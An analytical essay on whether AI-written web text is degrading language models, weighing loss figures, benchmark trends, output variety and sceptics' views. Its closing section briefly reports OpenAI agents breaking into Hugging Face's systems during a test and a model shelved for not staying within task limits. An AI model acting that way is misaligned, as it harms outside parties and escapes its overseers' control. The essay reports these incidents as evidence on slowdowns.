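In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion internally, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The explanations included a shortage of good text, according to The Information's sources, who also said that Orion, which had trained partly on output from older models, resembled those models in some ways.

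OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 138 on the ECI, about 8 points above GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, and higher than any other model that didn't reason at length before answering. But it scored about 5 points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had built on GPT-4o. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved on GPT-4o by more than the larger pretraining run had, and for less money.

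OpenAI then gave GPT-5 less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to market pressure and a shortage of chips, especially in any one location. A much larger pretraining run would have meant waiting another year, while OpenAI could release a better reasoning model by the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute overall than GPT-4.5.

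*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of successive pretrained models on internal computer code that OpenAI kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced new mathematical results. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token an average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Loss fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to the later model as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

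Almost all of the fall in loss came in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and is lower still for an unreleased model. Pachocki attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems that helped with the research.

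Degraded data does not easily explain this sequence. The stall coincided with the early spread of AI text, but the loss fell fastest when AI text was most common. GPT-4.5 also improved during the stall, when OpenAI paid for a larger run. A shortage of compute fits both facts better. But OpenAI may have chosen not to pretrain larger models in 2025 partly because good text was scarce, and then found better data or learned to use its data better.

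### How far to trust the loss figures

Changes in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the graph. GPT-4o introduced a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which can produce fewer and longer tokens. Each longer token is harder to predict, so a newer model can look worse than it is. Dividing the loss by the amount of text in each token removes the problem:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × bytes per token)

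A model with a loss of 0.80 on 4-byte tokens predicts the text as well as a model with a loss of 0.88 on 4.4-byte tokens, because both need 0.29 bits per byte. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change in token size, some of the apparent stall after GPT-4 may not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the economics of AI scaling, also suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test data.

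Microsoft's MAI-2 Base gives the recent figures some support. It scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's internal code, so a model can reach a low loss without having seen it. OpenAI had also already judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on internal code, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, so it didn't choose the measure to suit the 2026 results.

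The choice of code is a more serious limitation because developers can generate code in bulk and test it by running it. A model could therefore get much better at predicting code while its training text about history or medicine got worse. A low loss also doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate, as Google DeepMind researchers pointed out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The loss on a fixed collection of human prose written after 2022 would better test the argument about AI text.

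### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. A few companies have released both kinds of model from the same or nearly the same pretraining, and comparing them gives a rough idea of what the rest of the training adds.

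| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |

These differences combine the effects of reinforcement learning and the much longer working that reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI's "Pro" models help separate the two effects because they spend more computation on each answer than the standard versions. They score only 0.3 points (GPT-5 Pro) to 3 points (GPT-5.5 Pro) higher. Extra computation per answer therefore explains little of the 14 points a year once a model already reasons at length. It may explain more of the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models.

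More reinforcement learning doesn't explain all the progress either. o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the ECI. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to that increase. It also estimated that developers could increase this compute by about another 30 times with the chips they had. At 4.4 points for each tenfold increase, that would add 6.5 points, but the best score rose by 19 points between o3 and GPT-6 Astra. Better methods, more chips and better pretraining must have produced the rest.

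The timing also suggests more than one cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began rising faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and that METR's results show a similar change in October 2024. Such changes are hard to date exactly, but better data and ordinary post-training may have contributed before reasoning models did.

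### Rare facts

A model with a high ECI score could still be in early collapse, when models begin to lose rare words and facts. Tests of obscure knowledge are better at detecting this loss, though they can't fully rule it out either.

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in specialist subjects. Its accuracy score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer rather than no answer. The overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

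Claude Fable 5 beat the previous leader by 7 points in June 2026, mainly because it answered more questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then cut OpenAI's hallucination rate from 92% to 51% without losing accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For a model that answers half the questions correctly, that would mean about 26 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 46. By November, the two newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest accuracy.

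Early collapse predicts the opposite. However, Artificial Analysis also found that accuracy rises strongly with model size among models whose size is public. A larger model can remember more rare facts even if its training data contains fewer of them, so growth in size could hide some damage.

Comparing models of similar size avoids that problem, at least for general ability. Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, scores 122 on the ECI, and Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, scores 131. Google reported pretraining them on 13 trillion and 14 trillion tokens, so neither size nor the amount of data can explain much of the difference. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, reached 142 in April 2026. Google had Gemma 3 learn from a larger model and has improved its post-training, so these scores don't isolate the quality of web text, but they show that a developer can build a much better model of the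 same size while the web fills with AI text.

### Variety and smaller languages

The evidence on variety is less reassuring. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies often gave similar answers to other open-ended requests too. Similarly, Elias appears frequently in stories from four current models.

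Post-training can cause this without any AI text in the pretraining data. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward r for each answer and a penalty for moving away from what it learned in pretraining. The probability it should end up giving an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to write two stories, and the people who rate them slightly prefer one, which gets 1 more point of reward. With β = 0.5, the preferred story becomes e² or 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the model writes it 88% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so more than 99% of the time. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of training did make a model's output much less varied than training on written examples.

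To test whether web data has made models' output less varied, researchers would have to compare models from different years before post-training. Some developers of open models release these pretrained versions, but no published comparison appears to separate the effect of AI text from the effects of other changes in the training data. Researchers therefore don't know whether pretrained models have lost variety since 2022. The sameness that users notice in chatbots is weak evidence that they have.

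Models should be vulnerable to degraded data in smaller languages, because the corpora are small and detectors miss most of the AI text in them. Much of the web text in these languages was already poor before ChatGPT because many sites published machine translations. OpenAI has tested its models on the MMLU knowledge test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Scores rose from GPT-4o to o1, but GPT-5 scored about the same as o3. These results show no decline, though multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model's Yoruba has become less natural. Damage would be easiest to miss in languages with even less text than Yoruba.

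### What the sceptics argue

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he took late-2024 reports of disappointing pretraining runs as confirmation. If this was a forecast that scores would stop rising, it has failed. His argument that language models make basic errors and cope badly with situations unlike their training data has held up better. The best models still give many wrong answers when they don't know a fact, and they fall short on Epoch's real-work tasks. Marcus attributes these failures to the lack of explicit reasoning and a proper model of the world, neither of which cleaner web text would supply.

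Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence however much text they have, because text leaves out most of what people learn from seeing and acting. He points out that a four-year-old child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. His argument is about the kind of data rather than its quality, so it would apply equally to a web written entirely by people. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against the view that language models can't learn to handle unfamiliar situations, although its games are far simpler than the physical world.

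Ord's argument is mainly about cost. Under an early scaling law, halving a model's loss would take about a million times as much compute. By his reading of OpenAI's published results, reinforcement learning took 10,000 times more compute to produce the same gain on a mathematics test as 100 times more reasoning at the time of use. Developers could afford large increases while reinforcement learning was a small part of their budgets, but not once it costs as much as pretraining. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

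Measurements up to December 2026 can't refute Ord's forecast about 2027. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks AI systems could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as that year. He has seen unreleased models that Ord hasn't, but he also works for a company that gains from high expectations. If Ord's forecast came true, it would be more relevant to a limit on capability, but the cause would be the price of compute. Data matters to his argument only because a pass-or-fail reward gives a model so little information per attempt.

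### Slowdowns with other causes

A future slowdown wouldn't by itself show that data was the cause. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149 on the ECI in April 2026, while GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 159. That gap is about eight months of progress at the recent pace. DeepSeek and OpenAI can crawl largely the same web. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model but could get 16,000.

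Safety decisions can also slow the measured trend. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It later shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Public indexes mostly cover released models, so a delay can look like a stall even when a company has a more capable model in-house. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to push loss below a set level until they can monitor their models better. If they did, pretraining would stop at that level, and anyone looking only at the graph could mistake the agreement's effect for a shortage of good data.
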